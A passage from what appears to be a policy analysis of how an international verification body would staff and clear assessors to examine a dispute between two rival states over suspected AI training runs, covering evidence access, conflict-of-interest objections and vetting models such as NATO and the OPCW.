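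| Assessors | Number | Can see A's evidence | Can see B's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From A** | 8 | Yes | No |
| **From B** | 8 | No | Yes |
| **From elsewhere, rejected by A** | 4 | No | Yes |
| **From elsewhere, rejected by B** | 4 | Yes | No |
| **From elsewhere, accepted by both** | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| **Total with access** | | 18 | 18 |

Eighteen people could now read each side's evidence, three times as many as under the stricter rule. But only the same six could read both sides' evidence, and someone has to compare the report from B's informant with A's logs. Under the narrower objection, an expert whom B had rejected could help those six by explaining A's logs, because she may read them too.

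Suppose five of the 30 assessors understand training runs across several data centres well enough to settle the dispute, and chance alone decides which groups they belong to. There is a 30 per cent chance that none of the five is among the six. The chance that none is among the 18 with access to A's evidence is below 1 per cent. If A's own eight nationals had to stand aside because of a conflict of interest, ten people would remain, and the chance of having no expert among them would be about 11 per cent. The odds would be worse if A used its objections to remove the people most likely to find something.

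The six would also have to be careful what they asked. If they asked an expert from A whether a particular building had used an unusual amount of electricity on 3 March, she might tell her government. A could then work out what B knew, and perhaps who had told B.

### Who would refuse what

How many people each rival rejected, and how much evidence it handed over, would depend partly on who had vetted and employed the assessors.

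If governments both cleared and lent the assessors, as NATO members do, A would refuse to show its logs to B's eight, because B had vouched for them, was paying them and would soon have them back. B would refuse A's eight for the same reasons. Each rival would probably use its other four objections on experts lent by its opponent's closest allies. A could also recall its own eight in protest at the finding, which would cut the number of people able to read A's evidence from 18 to ten. The greatest danger would be to the six, since A might persuade a smaller country that depended on trade with A to recall one of them.

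Suppose instead that the body employed all 30 assessors, but they still needed clearances from their home states. A could no longer recall anyone, and an assessor from a small country would not have to worry about her next posting in its civil service. But her government, under pressure from A, could withdraw her clearance, and she would lose access to the case, though she would keep her salary. The treaty could prevent this by providing that losing her clearance bars her only from her home state's evidence. B would still refuse to show its evidence to the eight assessors from A, because it would worry just as much about their loyalty to A if the body paid them.

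The least attractive combination would be for governments to lend the assessors and the body to vet them, because it has the disadvantages of secondment without the thorough investigation that a national clearance provides. A would object that B's eight assessors still depended on B for their careers. B would object that the body's checks were too shallow for people who might learn an informant's name, and B's secrecy laws might forbid it to show the assessors the report. The body's checks would still help to find fake qualifications and undisclosed ties to A's company.

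If the body both vetted and employed the assessors, as the OPCW does, neither government could recall them or take away their clearances. The two rivals might then accept more of the 14 from other countries, but probably no more of each other's nationals. A might let the assessors it accepted read the training logs on computers at its own company, so that no copies left the building. B would probably hand over its satellite images but withhold the informant's report, or provide only a summary that hid the source.

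A would reply that a summary from its main rival proved nothing. The assessors could test the accusation by checking whether any of A's other data centres had done the missing work. But some of those centres might run military systems, and A would have to open their records to people no government had cleared. A would probably refuse, even if innocent. The six would then have satellite images of a building, a summary they could not check and a training log that A might have edited, and they might have to report that they could neither confirm nor withdraw the finding.
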